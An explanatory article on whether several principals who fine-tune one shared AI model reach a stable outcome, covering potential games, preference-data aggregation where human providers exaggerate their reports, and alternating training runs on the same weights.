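# Do several principals who fine-tune one shared model reach a stable outcome?

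## Principals, shared models and potential games

Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an already trained AI model behaves. Developers use it to turn a language model, which at first only continues text, into an assistant with a particular manner, skills and limits. A *principal* is a person, organisation or overseer who adjusts a model toward its own goal. A *shared model* is one whose behaviour several principals influence, and a principal's *target* is the behaviour it most wants from that model. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, can help determine whether several principals who keep adjusting one model ever stop, and how the model behaves if they do.

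Three principals might shape a chatbot that answers questions about money. The developer wants it to help millions of people and to refuse rarely. A bank that licenses it wants it to give no investment advice, because bad advice brings complaints. A financial regulator wants a warning on anything risky. The developer can retrain the model, the bank can send back examples of good and bad answers, and the regulator can impose a duty that the developer has to train for. Each then looks at the result and may act again. Some regulators already have this kind of power. *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that on 31 August 2026 the European Union added ChatGPT to its list of services under stricter rules, the first chatbot on it. The listing gave OpenAI four months to start assessing and reducing risks to users' well-being and public security.

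Principals who adapt a shared model are not always in conflict. *Fine-Tuning Games* (2023) models a developer who builds a general-purpose system and several specialist businesses that each then improve it for their own domain. In this setup, the parties bargain over the terms, and a law firm's improvements do not undo a hospital's. The problem is harder when the principals' changes affect the same behaviour.

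### How training turns preferences into behaviour

Much fine-tuning starts from preference data: pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a mark on the better one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual next step, which is to fit a *reward model*, a program that gives each answer a score. The fit relies on the *Bradley–Terry model*, a rule under which an option's chance of being preferred depends only on the difference between two scores:

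P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these percentages.

The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high reward while staying close to a reference model. The standard objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) between the new model and the reference model. The reference model is an *anchor*, a fixed model or dataset that the penalty pulls each round of training back toward. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, and the reward for one is 1 higher than for the other. With β = 1, the model that maximizes the objective gives the better answer 73% of the time, and with β = 0.1 it does so 99.995% of the time. A weak anchor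 (a small β) thus makes it easier for the model to *collapse*, or concentrate its outputs on a very narrow set.

Lambert's anchor is the model at the start of the run. If another principal later starts a new run from the fine-tuned model, that model becomes the anchor, and nothing keeps the whole sequence of runs near the original model.

### Games and potential functions

A game consists of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. A *best response* is a choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others are doing. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. The *learning dynamics* are the rule by which players revise their choices from round to round. This rule is separate from the game and its equilibria, and the same game can settle under one rule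 and not under another. *Cycling* means that the choices, or the model, keep returning near earlier states without settling. *Drift* means steady movement in one direction that does not stop by itself.

Some games have a feature that makes all this much easier to analyse. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley set out the theory in 1996, in *Potential Games*. An exact *potential function* P assigns one number to each combination of choices, such that whenever one player alone changes its choice, the change in P equals the change in that player's payoff. Write u_i for player i's payoff, a_i and b_i for two of its choices, and c for everything the others are doing. Then

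u_i(b_i, c) − u_i(a_i, c) = P(b_i, c) − P(a_i, c)

for every player and every such change. A *weighted* potential allows each player a fixed positive weight w_i, so that the change in payoff is w_i times the change in P. An *ordinal* potential matches only the signs: P rises exactly when the player who moves gains. A game with a potential function is a *potential game*, and its Nash equilibria are the combinations at which no single player's change of choice raises P.

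Suppose principals A and B each set part of a model's policy on risky questions, and each part can be strict or lenient. If the parts do not match, the model behaves incoherently and is worth nothing to either principal. A prefers both parts to be strict, while B prefers both to be lenient.

| A's choice | B's choice | Payoff to A | Payoff to B | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| strict | strict | 2 | 1 | 2 |
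| lenient | strict | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| lenient | lenient | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| strict | lenient | 0 | 0 | 1 |

We can find the potential by going around the square one player at a time. Starting with both strict, A switches to lenient and loses 2, then B follows and gains 2. A goes back to strict and loses 1, then B follows and gains 1. The sum is −2 + 2 − 1 + 1 = 0, so the total gain between any two combinations is the same by either route. That total can serve as the potential if we assign 0 to "A lenient, B strict" and add up the gains from there.

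The same test works for any game. *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (2011) states that an exact potential exists if and only if the movers' gains sum to zero around every closed loop of one-player changes. Monderer and Shapley proved that it is enough to check loops of four moves, in which two players each change strategy and then change back.

Differences in the potential track what a principal would gain by switching alone, not how well anyone is doing. Both principals get a payoff of 0 in either mismatch, but the potential differs. It is 1 when A is strict and B is lenient, where each has chosen its own favourite and would gain 1 by switching to the other's. When A is lenient and B is strict, the potential is 0, and each has chosen the other's favourite and would gain 2 by switching back to its own.

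Small changes to the table can rule out an exact potential but leave a weaker kind. Doubling B's payoffs makes the gains around the loop sum to 3, so no exact potential exists, but the same P is still a weighted potential, with weight 2 for B. If instead A gains 1 from being strict whatever B does, and B gains 1 from matching A, then A's gains around the loop cancel and B's add up to 2. No choice of weights gives a weighted potential in this case, but an ordinal potential still exists because the moves that help the mover never form a loop.

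Fine-tuning choices are often continuous: how much data to add, how heavy a penalty to set. If each player picks a number x_i from an interval and the payoffs are smooth, an exact potential exists if and only if, for every pair of players,

∂²u_i / ∂x_i∂x_j = ∂²u_j / ∂x_i∂x_j

In words, j's input must change i's incentive to raise its own input by exactly as much as i's input changes j's. This is the loop test applied to an infinitely small square. Suppose A and B each add a number to a shared caution dial, which then reads x_A + x_B. A wants it at +1, B wants it at −1, and each loses the square of the distance from its target. Both cross-derivatives equal −2, so this is a potential game, with P = −(x_A + x_B)² + 2x_A − 2x_B. The condition fails, for example, when A wants its part of a model to match B's and B wants the parts to differ.

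### Why improvement by one player at a time ends

Suppose principals change their choices one at a time, and only when the change raises their own payoff. Every such change raises P, so no combination of choices can recur. If there are finitely many combinations, the changes must eventually stop, and they can stop only at a Nash equilibrium, where no principal can raise its own payoff by changing its choice alone.

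The argument uses only the sign of each change, so an ordinal potential is enough. Conversely, if one-at-a-time improving moves in a finite game never form a loop, the game has a potential that rises with every such move. *Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games* (2026) credits this result to Monderer and Shapley and to a 2004 paper by Kukushkin. One such potential assigns each combination minus the length of the longest chain of improving moves that starts there. In the strict-or-lenient game, it is 0 for the two matches and −1 for the two mismatches.

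The order in which the principals move hardly matters. *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* (2021) notes that play in a potential game reaches an equilibrium under a fixed rota or a random order, provided that every player who can still improve gets a turn. The principals also don't need to know each other's targets. *The Battling Influencers Game* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a player who sees the others' latest actions and reduces its own loss also lowers the potential (the paper minimises the potential rather than maximising it, which only flips the sign).

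This is a strong guarantee for such a weak assumption about the players, but it puts no useful limit on the time taken. *Coordination Games on Weighted Directed Graphs* (2019) notes that chains of improving moves can be exponentially long.

The stable outcome need not be unique. In the strict-or-lenient game, both outcomes in which the principals match have potential 2. From "A strict, B lenient", whichever principal moves first gives way and the other gets the policy it prefers, so timing alone determines how the model behaves. Play can also stop below the highest potential. *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization* (2026) gives a two-player game whose potential peaks at (0, 0). If the first player starts at 4, best responses stop at (4, −4) because the players' shared benefit has a kink. When that benefit is smooth, the same procedure reaches the peak.

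The result also need not be good. Suppose two principals can each insist on a disclaimer in every answer. Each gains 1 from its own disclaimer and loses 2 from the other's. The number of disclaimers is an exact potential. Both principals insist and end at −1, although both would have had 0 with no disclaimers.

The guarantee also fails when all the principals update at the same time. If the strict-or-lenient game starts at "A strict, B lenient" and each principal responds to the other's last move, they switch to "A lenient, B strict", then switch back, and never match. *Resource Allocation Game on Social Networks* (2018) observes that games like this one, called battle of the sexes, are the standard example of the problem. Garrido-Merchán (2026) gives the general reason in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, which is that treating the other players as a fixed environment is correct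 only while their behavior stays the same, and it changes while they are all learning.

In *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*, Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025) drew the potential of each combination of choices at random and let all players respond simultaneously. They proved that two players with enough choices each almost always fall into a two-step cycle, with a 95% chance of doing so within about ten rounds. The cycle mixes the choices of two Nash equilibria, as the mismatches above do. In their simulations with three or more players, the probability of reaching an equilibrium approached one as the number of choices grew. In both cases, the potentials of similar combinations were unrelated, whereas two nearly identical training datasets would presumably have nearly identical payoffs. The two-player result is therefore a warning that two principals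 who update together may cycle, but a poor estimate of how often they would.

Finally, the condition that the game is finite matters because without it the potential can rise forever. In the dial game, nothing limits the inputs. Both start at 0. A moves to 1, and the dial reads +1. B moves to −2, and the dial reads −1. A then moves to 3, B to −4, and so on. The potential goes 0, 1, 5, 9, 13 and keeps rising, while the dial alternates between the two targets and the inputs drift apart.

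### Three ways to influence a shared model

What counts as a "choice" in these games depends on how a principal gets at the model.

Principals can supply data for somebody else to train on. Lambert notes that multiple stakeholders often curate the data used in preference training, through a mix of paid work and ordinary consumer use. Wu and colleagues simplify this to a weighted sum, in which the model ends up at w_0x_0 + w_1x_1 + … + w_nx_n, where x_i is principal i's contribution, w_i is its influence, and x_0 is background material that no principal controls. The contributions combine without erasing one another, although a principal who expects opposition has a reason to exaggerate. Principals can also influence the data through *curation*, choosing which of a model's outputs become training data for its next version.

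Principals can instead take turns training the same weights, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Each run starts where the last one finished and can undo its changes. An earlier principal's work then matters only through what remains of it, so the order of runs and the strength of the anchor matter too. According to Lambert, leading models in 2026 go through many rounds of training, but each model's rounds happen inside one company, so they are no evidence about rival organisations.

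Each principal can instead control a separate part of the system, such as the standing instructions, a filter on the outputs, a small set of add-on weights or its own reward signal. No principal can overwrite another's part, but the behaviour depends on all the parts. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which the model's weights stay frozen. Each principal attaches incentives to the candidate next words, up to a cap set by how much it values them, and subtracts what it offers from its own payoff. The probability of each word is then proportional to π_0 × e^(Y/τ), where π_0 is its probability in the original model, Y is the total incentive on it, and τ is the strength of the anchor. The principals in this paper are reward models, not organisations, and they represent different objectives that a user might want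 to balance.

In practice one organisation may use several of these routes. The bank can send feedback and also write the chatbot's standing instructions, while the regulator changes the developer's payoffs rather than the data or weights. The distinction still matters for the mathematics. A dataset or a filter stays in place until its owner changes it, so the definitions of best response and equilibrium apply directly. When principals overwrite the same weights, each round starts from the weights the previous round left, so a potential for the choices made in a single round may not determine where the model ends up.

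### Three meanings of "stable"

"Stable" can mean that the model's output settles, that the principals' choices settle, or that the result survives small changes in the setup. An outcome can easily be stable in one of these senses but not in another.

The model's output can settle while the principals' choices keep changing. If both principals in the dial game move at once, again starting from 0, their inputs go to +1 and −1, then +2 and −2, then +3 and −3. The dial reads 0 in every round, so a user of the model would see no change while the principals put in more and more effort to cancel each other out. Conversely, if two organisations take turns training the same weights, each on a dataset it never changes, their choices are settled, but the model may swing back and forth with every turn.

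Many different combinations of the principals' choices can produce the same equilibrium output. In an example from Wu and colleagues, two principals each contribute a point in a square, and the model sits at the average of the two points. Their targets lie on opposite sides of the centre. At equilibrium, the contributions sit at opposite edges of the square along the direction in which the principals disagree. In the other direction, both want the centre, so any two contributions that cancel are consistent with equilibrium. There are therefore infinitely many equilibria, all with the model at the centre. Chen and colleagues likewise prove that the equilibrium output of their game is unique, as is the total incentive behind it. Their paper leaves open whether the principals ever reach equilibrium, because its convergence theorem assumes that the procedure converges and then describes the point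 it reaches.

In the strict-or-lenient game, a principal who leaves a match loses at least 1, so both equilibria remain if every payoff shifts by less than 0.5. But changing a single payoff by any amount removes the exact potential, because the gains around the loop no longer sum to zero. Real payoffs will never cancel perfectly. *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* therefore measures how much the gains from one-player moves differ between a given game and a potential game, and uses the potential game to describe play in games close to it. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues also found in simulations that their results held without an exact potential, as long as the players' payoffs were highly correlated.

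Chen and colleagues prove that small errors in the rewards or in the original model shift the equilibrium only slightly, provided that the anchor τ is strong enough. Define a principal's surplus in a word as the word's value to that principal minus what it already offers for the word. Their payoff formula implies that a principal gains from offering more only if its surplus in the word exceeds its average surplus by more than τ. But even in the mildest case, with two principals and two candidate words, the theorem applies only when τ is at least 64 times any principal's surplus in any word. At such a τ, the outcome is robust because no principal gains from offering anything, so the model keeps its original behaviour.

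## Data providers who pull one model toward different targets

Many organisations that want to influence a model cannot train it themselves and can only supply examples or ratings to the developer. They have a reason to exaggerate, which is clearest when the developer averages what it receives.

Suppose two labelers each report how often one answer should be preferred to another, and their reports are averaged. If the first reports 40%, a second who believes 60% can report 80% to bring the average to 60%. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave an early numerical example of such misreporting in preference training. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) describes how a rater may give a language model's responses a 0 or a 10 to pull the overall rating toward their real opinion, and how a weather forecaster may overstate the chance of rain so that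 the forecast counts for more in a combined prediction.

These examples show why one provider exaggerates, but not what outcome results when every provider does. Wu and colleagues answered that question with the Battling Influencers Game, the weighted-sum model from the previous section.

### The game and its potential

Each provider i submits a report x_i from a limited range. In practice the report is a dataset, and x_i is the behaviour the model would learn from that dataset alone. As before, the model's output is x̂ = w_0x_0 + w_1x_1 + … + w_nx_n. Provider i has influence w_i, target t_i and loss (x̂ − t_i)². For now, we treat behaviour as having a single dimension, such as caution, that runs from −1 to 1.

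To find the potential, expand the loss:

(x̂ − t_i)² = x̂² − 2t_ix̂ + t_i²

Suppose provider i alone changes its report. The last term stays fixed. The middle term changes only through w_ix_i, the provider's own part of x̂, so it changes by exactly as much as −2w_it_ix_i does. The first term is the same for every provider. We can therefore combine all the incentives in one function:

P = −x̂² + 2(w_1t_1x_1 + … + w_nt_nx_n)

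When only provider i moves, the other providers' terms in the bracket do not change, and P rises by exactly as much as provider i's loss falls, so P is an exact potential.

P is also concave, so it has no lower peaks where play could get stuck. Wu and colleagues prove that the equilibria are exactly the combinations of reports that maximise P. There may be infinitely many, but they all give the same output. If two equilibria had different outputs, the −x̂² term would make P higher halfway between them than at either, so neither could be a maximum.

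The case of two providers with equal influence shows what P rewards. Suppose A's target is −0.1, B's is 0.3, and the output is the average of their reports. Let g be half the gap between the reports, (x_B − x_A)/2. Then P becomes

P = 0.01 − (x̂ − 0.1)² + 0.4g

The squared term pulls the output toward 0.1, the average of the two targets. The last term grows as the reports move apart, so without limits on the reports, P would have no maximum and the game no equilibrium. With limits of −1 and 1, the gap is widest when A reports −1 and B reports 1, which puts the output at 0. If A reported −0.8 instead, the output would be 0.1, but P would fall from 0.40 to 0.37. The equilibrium output is therefore 0, the midpoint of the permitted range, rather than 0.1.

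### Why at most one provider holds back

Wu and colleagues prove that if all the targets differ, then at any equilibrium all providers except possibly one exaggerate their reports as far as the range allows.

When provider i raises its report slightly, P changes at the rate 2w_i(t_i − x̂). A provider with room to move in both directions can be at its best response only if this rate is zero, meaning the output x̂ equals its target t_i. The output cannot equal two different targets, so when two providers with different targets are both at their best responses, at most one of them has room to move in both directions.

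The one exception, if there is one, gets exactly the behaviour it wants, but usually not by reporting honestly. Suppose A's target is −0.5 and B's is −0.2. A reports −1, the lowest value allowed, and B reports 0.6, which brings the average to −0.2. B wants a model slightly less cautious than neutral but submits data that favours much more caution, so anyone who inferred B's values from its data would get even the direction wrong.

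When behaviour has several dimensions, the theorem guarantees only that a provider's report is on the boundary of the permitted set. Such a report can be extreme in one dimension and moderate in the rest. If each dimension has its own limits, however, the argument applies to each one separately, and at most one provider stops short of the limits on any dimension where all the targets differ.

Some providers want as much caution as they can get, or as little, rather than a specific level. Wu and colleagues also analyse this case. Such a provider does best by pushing to the limit, whatever the others do, so it needs no information about them.

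### The simulated contest

Wu and colleagues tested whether the theory still predicts the outcome when a developer trains on preference data instead of averaging reports. They simulated two providers, with targets of −0.1 and 0.3, who could each adopt any "ideal point" between −1 and 1. A provider's score for an answer was minus the squared distance between the answer and the provider's adopted ideal point. Each provider labelled 10,000 pairs of answers, drawn at random from −10 to 10, and the labels followed the Bradley–Terry model. The developer's algorithm then fitted the single ideal point that best explained all 20,000 labels.

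Both providers started honestly. In round 1, A searched in six steps for the ideal point that would bring the fitted output to its own target, given B's existing labels, and refitted the model at each step. It then relabelled all its pairs. B did the same in round 2, and A again in round 3. The potential in the table is calculated assuming that the output is the exact average.

| Round | Who moves | A's report | B's report | Average of reports | Fitted output | Potential |
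|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nobody | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.100 | 0.103 | 0.09 |
| 1 | A | −0.536 | 0.3 | −0.118 | −0.101 | 0.13 |
| 2 | B | −0.536 | 1 | 0.232 | 0.209 | 0.30 |
| 3 | A | −1 | 1 | 0.000 | 0.024 | 0.40 |

In round 1, A got almost exactly what it wanted. B then moved its report to the limit but still fell short of 0.3, and A responded by moving to the opposite limit. Neither could improve its result after that, so the contest ended with reports of −1 and 1.

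The fitted output stayed within about 0.025 of the simple average throughout, even though the fitting procedure is not linear. The final output, 0.024, is much closer to the midpoint of the range than to the average target. This is one run, but the theory predicted both the final reports and the approximate output.

The contest helped A and hurt B. With honest reports, each had a squared loss of about 0.04. By the end, A's loss had fallen to about 0.015 and B's had risen to 0.076. B did worse because its target was further from the midpoint, not because of its tactics.

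### How limits and influence determine the output

If A's target moved from −0.1 to −0.9, the average target would fall from 0.1 to −0.3, but the equilibrium output would stay at 0 because A was already reporting −1. The limits on reports matter much more. If the developer allowed reports from −1 to 2, A would still report −1, B would report 1.6, and the output would be 0.3, which is B's target. Whoever designs the rating scale, or decides which data is too extreme to accept, can therefore determine the output without stating a target.

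Economists had solved the one-dimensional version of this game much earlier, as a voting problem. Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, study rules under which the outcome is a weighted average of the votes. One example is a French training tax, where each firm chooses which institution gets its money, so the overall split is an average weighted by tax paid. They show that the equilibrium outcome is a median. For two providers, it is the median of A's target, B's target, and the output that results when each provider reports its own extreme.

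On the −1 to 1 scale, the third number is 2w − 1, where w is B's share of the total influence. With equal shares it is 0, which lies between the two targets, so the output is 0. If B's share is 45%, the third number is −0.1 and the output is A's target. If B's share is 65%, the third number is 0.3 and the output is B's target. A fairly small shift in influence therefore moves the output from one provider's target to the other's. Once it reaches either target, further shifts in the same direction have no effect.

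The game treats influence as fixed. If influence depended on the volume of data, providers would presumably compete on volume as well. Renault and Trannoy's result implies that if two allies want to move the output in the same direction, they gain nothing by transferring influence between themselves, because only their total influence affects the outcome.

With many providers, exaggeration can move the output a long way from the average of their true targets, but that average still limits how far. If a large number of providers have equal influence and report targets on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly all of them report 0 or 1, so the output y equals the share of providers whose true targets are above y. The average target must then be at least y², because a share y of the targets are at least y. If the average target is 0.5, y therefore can't be above about 0.71 or, by symmetry, below about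 0.29. Renault and Trannoy (2011) give this result as 0.5 plus or minus roughly 0.2.

Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019) show in *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation* that discarding the most extreme reports mostly fails to stop players from exaggerating. Under trimming, nearly anything can be a Nash equilibrium, because nobody can change the result alone if everybody reports the same number. They therefore look for outcomes that no group of players could jointly improve on. In those outcomes, everyone except possibly one player still reports an extreme, unless the rule discards everything but the median. Trimming also moves the output further from the midpoint.

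### When providers move at the same time

In the simulation, A and B took turns. *Generalized average rules as stable Nash mechanisms to implement generalized median rules* (Yamamura and Kawasaki, 2013) proves that, for one-dimensional averaging rules, any path of best responses from any starting point leads to an equilibrium. This result, like the general guarantee for potential games, depends on players moving one at a time. A developer, however, is more likely to collect a batch of data from everyone, retrain, and repeat, as in Hao and Duan's model, where rounds might be a week apart.

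Suppose first that providers adjust cautiously. In each round, A and B both move their reports by a tenth of the distance from the current output to their own target. Both start by reporting their true targets, so the output is 0.1, which is 0.2 above A's target and 0.2 below B's. A lowers its report by 0.02 and B raises its report by 0.02, so the average stays at 0.1. Without limits, this would repeat every round, and the reports would keep moving apart while the output stayed the same, as in the dial game. With limits of −1 and 1, B reaches its limit after 35 rounds, when A is at −0.8. A keeps lowering its report, B can no longer offset the change, and the output falls from 0.1 to 0 over the next 14 rounds.

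The rewritten potential explains both phases. Small simultaneous steps increase P, and before the providers reach the limits, they do so by holding the output at the average target and widening the gap. A developer who monitored only the model's behaviour would have seen no change for 35 rounds and then an unexplained shift, although the providers' data would have shown the trend from the start.

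Larger adjustments can keep the output from ever settling. For example, suppose three providers have equal influence, targets of −0.1, 0 and 0.1, and the same limits. All three begin by reporting 1, so the output is 1. Each then calculates its best response, assuming the others won't change their reports. The other two reports total 2, so a provider with target t would ideally report 3t − 2. The ideal reports are therefore −2.3, −2 and −1.7, all beyond the limit, so all three providers report −1 and the output is −1. In the next round, the other two reports total −2, the ideal reports are 1.7, 2 and 2.3, and all three providers report 1 again. The output alternates between 1 and −1 forever, even though every provider's target is within 0.1 of zero.

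This game has an exact potential and a single equilibrium, with reports of −1, 0 and 1 and an output of 0. If the three providers take turns from the same starting point, they reach it in one pass. The first moves to −1, the second moves to 0, and the third stays at 1. The potential rises from −1 to 0.02 and then to 0.13. When they all move at once, each provider tries to correct the whole error alone, so their combined correction is three times the error. With n equal providers and no binding limits, each round multiplies the output's distance from the average target by −(n − 1), so with three providers the distance doubles and changes sign.

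How serious this problem is depends on details that the theory leaves open. If the same three providers start from honest reports, they reach the equilibrium in three rounds even when they all move at once, because the model's initial output is already at the average target. Moving only halfway toward the best response also solves the problem in this example. If all three start with reports of 1, they all move to 0, and the output stays at 0 from then on. Simultaneous moves are therefore most dangerous when there are several providers, they all move the full distance to their best responses, and the model starts far from what they want. Providers who want to move the model in a direction rather than to a target do not have this problem, because their best responses do not depend on one another.

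### When misreporting has a cost

So far providers have faced no penalty for exaggerating, but in practice they might face audits, damage to their reputation, or the expense of producing labels that their own staff disagree with. Suppose each provider also incurs a penalty of 0.5(x_i − t_i)², half the square of its misreport. This penalty depends only on the provider's own choice, so subtracting all the providers' penalties from P still gives an exact potential.

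A and B again have targets of −0.1 and 0.3. Each provider now exaggerates until exaggerating slightly more would hurt it as much as it helps. With these numbers, that happens when its misreport is as large as the distance between the output and its target. A therefore reports −0.3 and B reports 0.5, which gives an output of 0.1. Each exaggerates by 0.2, and the output is 0.2 away from each target.

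The exaggerations cancel, so the output is back at the average target, but the data is still dishonest. Each provider loses 0.02 and gets the same model that honest data from both would have produced. Neither can stop exaggerating alone, because the output would then move toward the other's target.

A smaller penalty for misreporting gives the same output until one provider's report reaches its limit. For A and B, this happens when the multiplier falls below 1/7. At 0.1, B reports 1, A reports about −0.89, and the output is about 0.06. The penalty must also be the same for both providers, or the output changes. If B's multiplier is 0.25 and A's is still 0.5, the output is 0.14, so the provider with the smaller penalty has more influence.

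A cost for misreporting can also stop the cycling. If the three providers who flipped between 1 and −1 each face a cost of 0.5 times the squared misreport, the output after the first round is −0.36 instead of −1. The output then alternates in sign, shrinks to 4/11 of its previous size each round, and converges to 0.

A developer can also deliberately discourage exaggeration. Park and colleagues designed payments that encourage honest reports, while Hao and Duan use no money and instead reduce the future influence of inaccurate labelers. Each labeler in their model states the probability that one answer is better than another. The developer releases the updated model, learns which answer customers preferred, and reduces each labeler's weight in proportion to its average squared error. A labeler that wants to keep its weight therefore does best to state the probability it believes. Hao and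 Duan prove that the combined forecast eventually does about as well as the most accurate labeler, and simulations with invented preferences support this result.

This would not settle a dispute between a bank and a regulator. Hao and Duan assume that labelers care about their total weight over time, and that customers' preferences are the correct standard. A regulator may want warnings precisely because customers dislike them. If the regulator's data lost influence every time customers preferred an answer without a warning, the developer would be taking the customers' side more than making the regulator honest.

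### When providers care about different things

The exact potential depended on the x̂² term being the same for everyone. With several dimensions of behaviour, this requires the providers to agree on how much each dimension matters. Suppose A's loss multiplies the squared error on some dimension by a, and B's loss multiplies it by b. A one-unit change in B's report then changes A's incentive on that dimension by −2aw_Aw_B, and a one-unit change in A's report changes B's incentive by −2bw_Aw_B. An exact potential requires these effects to be equal, so a must equal b on every dimension. A weighted potential still exists if A cares twice as much as B about every dimension, but not if A cares more about one dimension and B about another.

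The consequences can be bad even when two data providers, A and B, share a target. Suppose the model's output varies in caution and length, and both providers want it at (0, 0). A counts errors in caution double, and B counts errors in length double. A can choose only a dataset at (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and B can choose only one at (1, −1) or (−1, 1). The output is the average of the datasets they choose.

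| A's dataset | B's dataset | Output (caution, length) | A's loss | B's loss | Who gains by switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | B |
| (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | A |
| (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | (0, −1) | 1 | 2 | B |
| (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (−1, 0) | 2 | 1 | A |

After the last row, A switches and play returns to the first row. The two providers want exactly the same model and disagree only about which errors are worse. Only one provider moves at a time and every move is a best response, but the model still circles its target forever. The game has no equilibrium in which each provider picks one dataset, so it cannot have even an ordinal potential.

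If A and B weighed both dimensions equally, all four rows would be equilibria. Wu and colleagues prove that the potential still exists when providers choose from finite collections of data and losses are plain squared distances, although the number of equilibria can then be very large. Different priorities and a coarse choice of data together cause the cycle. If providers can report any value within separate limits on each dimension, a provider's best report on caution doesn't depend on how much it cares about length. Best responses are then the same as they would be with equal priorities, and providers who take turns settle as before.

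Separate limits are not always realistic, because more data on one behaviour may mean less on another. *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021) studies votes on how to divide a fixed sum among several projects. Each voter's dissatisfaction is measured by how much money is in the wrong place, rather than by squared distance. If all the voters' ideals differ, at most one voter in equilibrium still proposes a division that gives something to every project. But with three or more projects there can be several equilibria, and in some of them another division would leave some voters better off and nobody worse off.

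### From simulated providers to real ones

Puppe and Rollmann also tested their theory on people, in groups of five who divided money among three projects. When the proposals were averaged, participants mostly proposed extreme divisions if the best strategy was easy to see, and did so less often if it was not. Louis and colleagues found widespread misreporting under averaging, again in groups of five. These experiments are better evidence about behaviour than a simulation whose players follow the theory by design. But the participants were individuals choosing numbers in a laboratory, and organisations assembling datasets may behave differently.

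The simulated providers had the unusual advantage of being able to rerun the developer's training procedure as often as they liked and relabel all their data after seeing the other side's. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues observe in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that people may have less incentive to manipulate a vote when they don't know the other voters' preferences, though they warn against relying on such ignorance. It would do little to prevent manipulation in the Battling Influencers Game, because a provider's best response is its current report plus (t_i − x̂)/w_i, as far as the limits allow. To calculate this, the provider needs to know its own influence and the model's current behaviour, but not the other providers' targets or reports.

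The formula does require the model to be a known average of the data, which is a larger assumption. In the simulation, the fitted output was close to an average when the answers were spread evenly over a wide range. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite earlier work showing that standard preference training in effect uses the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. The Borda count also rewards misreporting, but the best misreport need not be a more extreme version of the truth.

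The damage may also be greater than under averaging, where a provider with influence w_i can move the output by at most 2w_i on the −1 to 1 scale. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that under existing training methods a single strategic labeler can make the result arbitrarily bad for the group. But any method that makes honesty optimal for k labelers performs, in the worst case, k times worse than the best possible policy.

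Finally, the simulation covered a single prompt. Real providers also choose which prompts to work on, and this can undo the stability even if every label is honest. In *Private Blotto* (2023), each labeler has a fixed opinion and chooses only which item to label. An item's result is the average opinion of those who label it, and every labeler incurs a penalty for items that nobody labels. Whenever there are at least four labelers and more items than labelers, some combination of opinions and penalties leaves the game with no equilibrium. In such a game, at least one labeler can always gain by switching items, so no potential function of any kind can exist.

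## Organisations that take turns training the same weights

Unlike data providers, organisations that take turns training the same weights can undo each other's work. Suppose organisations A and B take turns. Each has a *loss*, a number that is low when the model behaves as that organisation wants. The *gradient* of a loss is the list of its slopes with respect to each weight, and a gradient step moves the weights a short distance in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Neither organisation changes its loss or data, or tries to accommodate the other.

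### Why the model follows the sum of the losses

Write θ for the weights, L_A and L_B for the losses, g_A and g_B for their gradients, and η for the step size. A's step takes the weights from θ to θ − ηg_A. B then takes a step using its own gradient at the new weights. If η is small, the weights have barely moved, so B's gradient is almost the same as it was at θ. After both steps, the weights are close to

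θ − η(g_A + g_B)

This is one step down the gradient of L_A + L_B. Over many small turns, the summed loss keeps falling until the model nears a point where the two gradients cancel. The sum therefore acts as a potential for the model's movement, even though neither organisation cares about it.

The sum of losses that the model descends depends on how each organisation trains. If A takes two steps for every one of B's, the model descends 2L_A + L_B instead of L_A + L_B. The same happens if A doubles its step size or multiplies its loss by two, even though doubling the loss doesn't change what A wants. The model settles at a compromise weighted by how strongly each organisation trains, and there is no reason to expect that compromise to be fair.

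The sum of the two organisations' losses is not a potential in the game-theory sense, because both organisations move the same variable, and a step that lowers one's loss can raise the sum. Suppose the model's behaviour is a single number x, A's target is 0, B's is 1, and each organisation's loss is the squared distance from its target. The sum is lowest at x = 0.5. If A moves x from there to 0.45, its own loss falls from 0.25 to 0.2025, but the sum rises from 0.5 to 0.505.

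No other function can serve as a potential either, not even an ordinal one, because improving moves can form a loop. If each organisation can set x directly, A moves it from 1 to 0 and B moves it back to 1, and each move benefits the organisation that makes it. The resting point of the summed loss is not a Nash equilibrium, since either organisation would gain from taking one more step. The model stays near that point only because the other organisation's next turn reverses the gain.

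### How widely the model swings

With steps of realistic size, the model ends up alternating between two positions. Suppose each turn moves the model a share s of the way from its current position to the target of the organisation training it. After enough turns, x is (1 − s)/(2 − s) after each of A's turns and 1/(2 − s) after each of B's. The last column below gives each organisation's squared error, averaged over the two positions.

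| Share of the distance covered per turn | After A's turn | After B's turn | Average squared error for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| one tenth | 0.474 | 0.526 | 0.251 |
| half | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.278 |
| all | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

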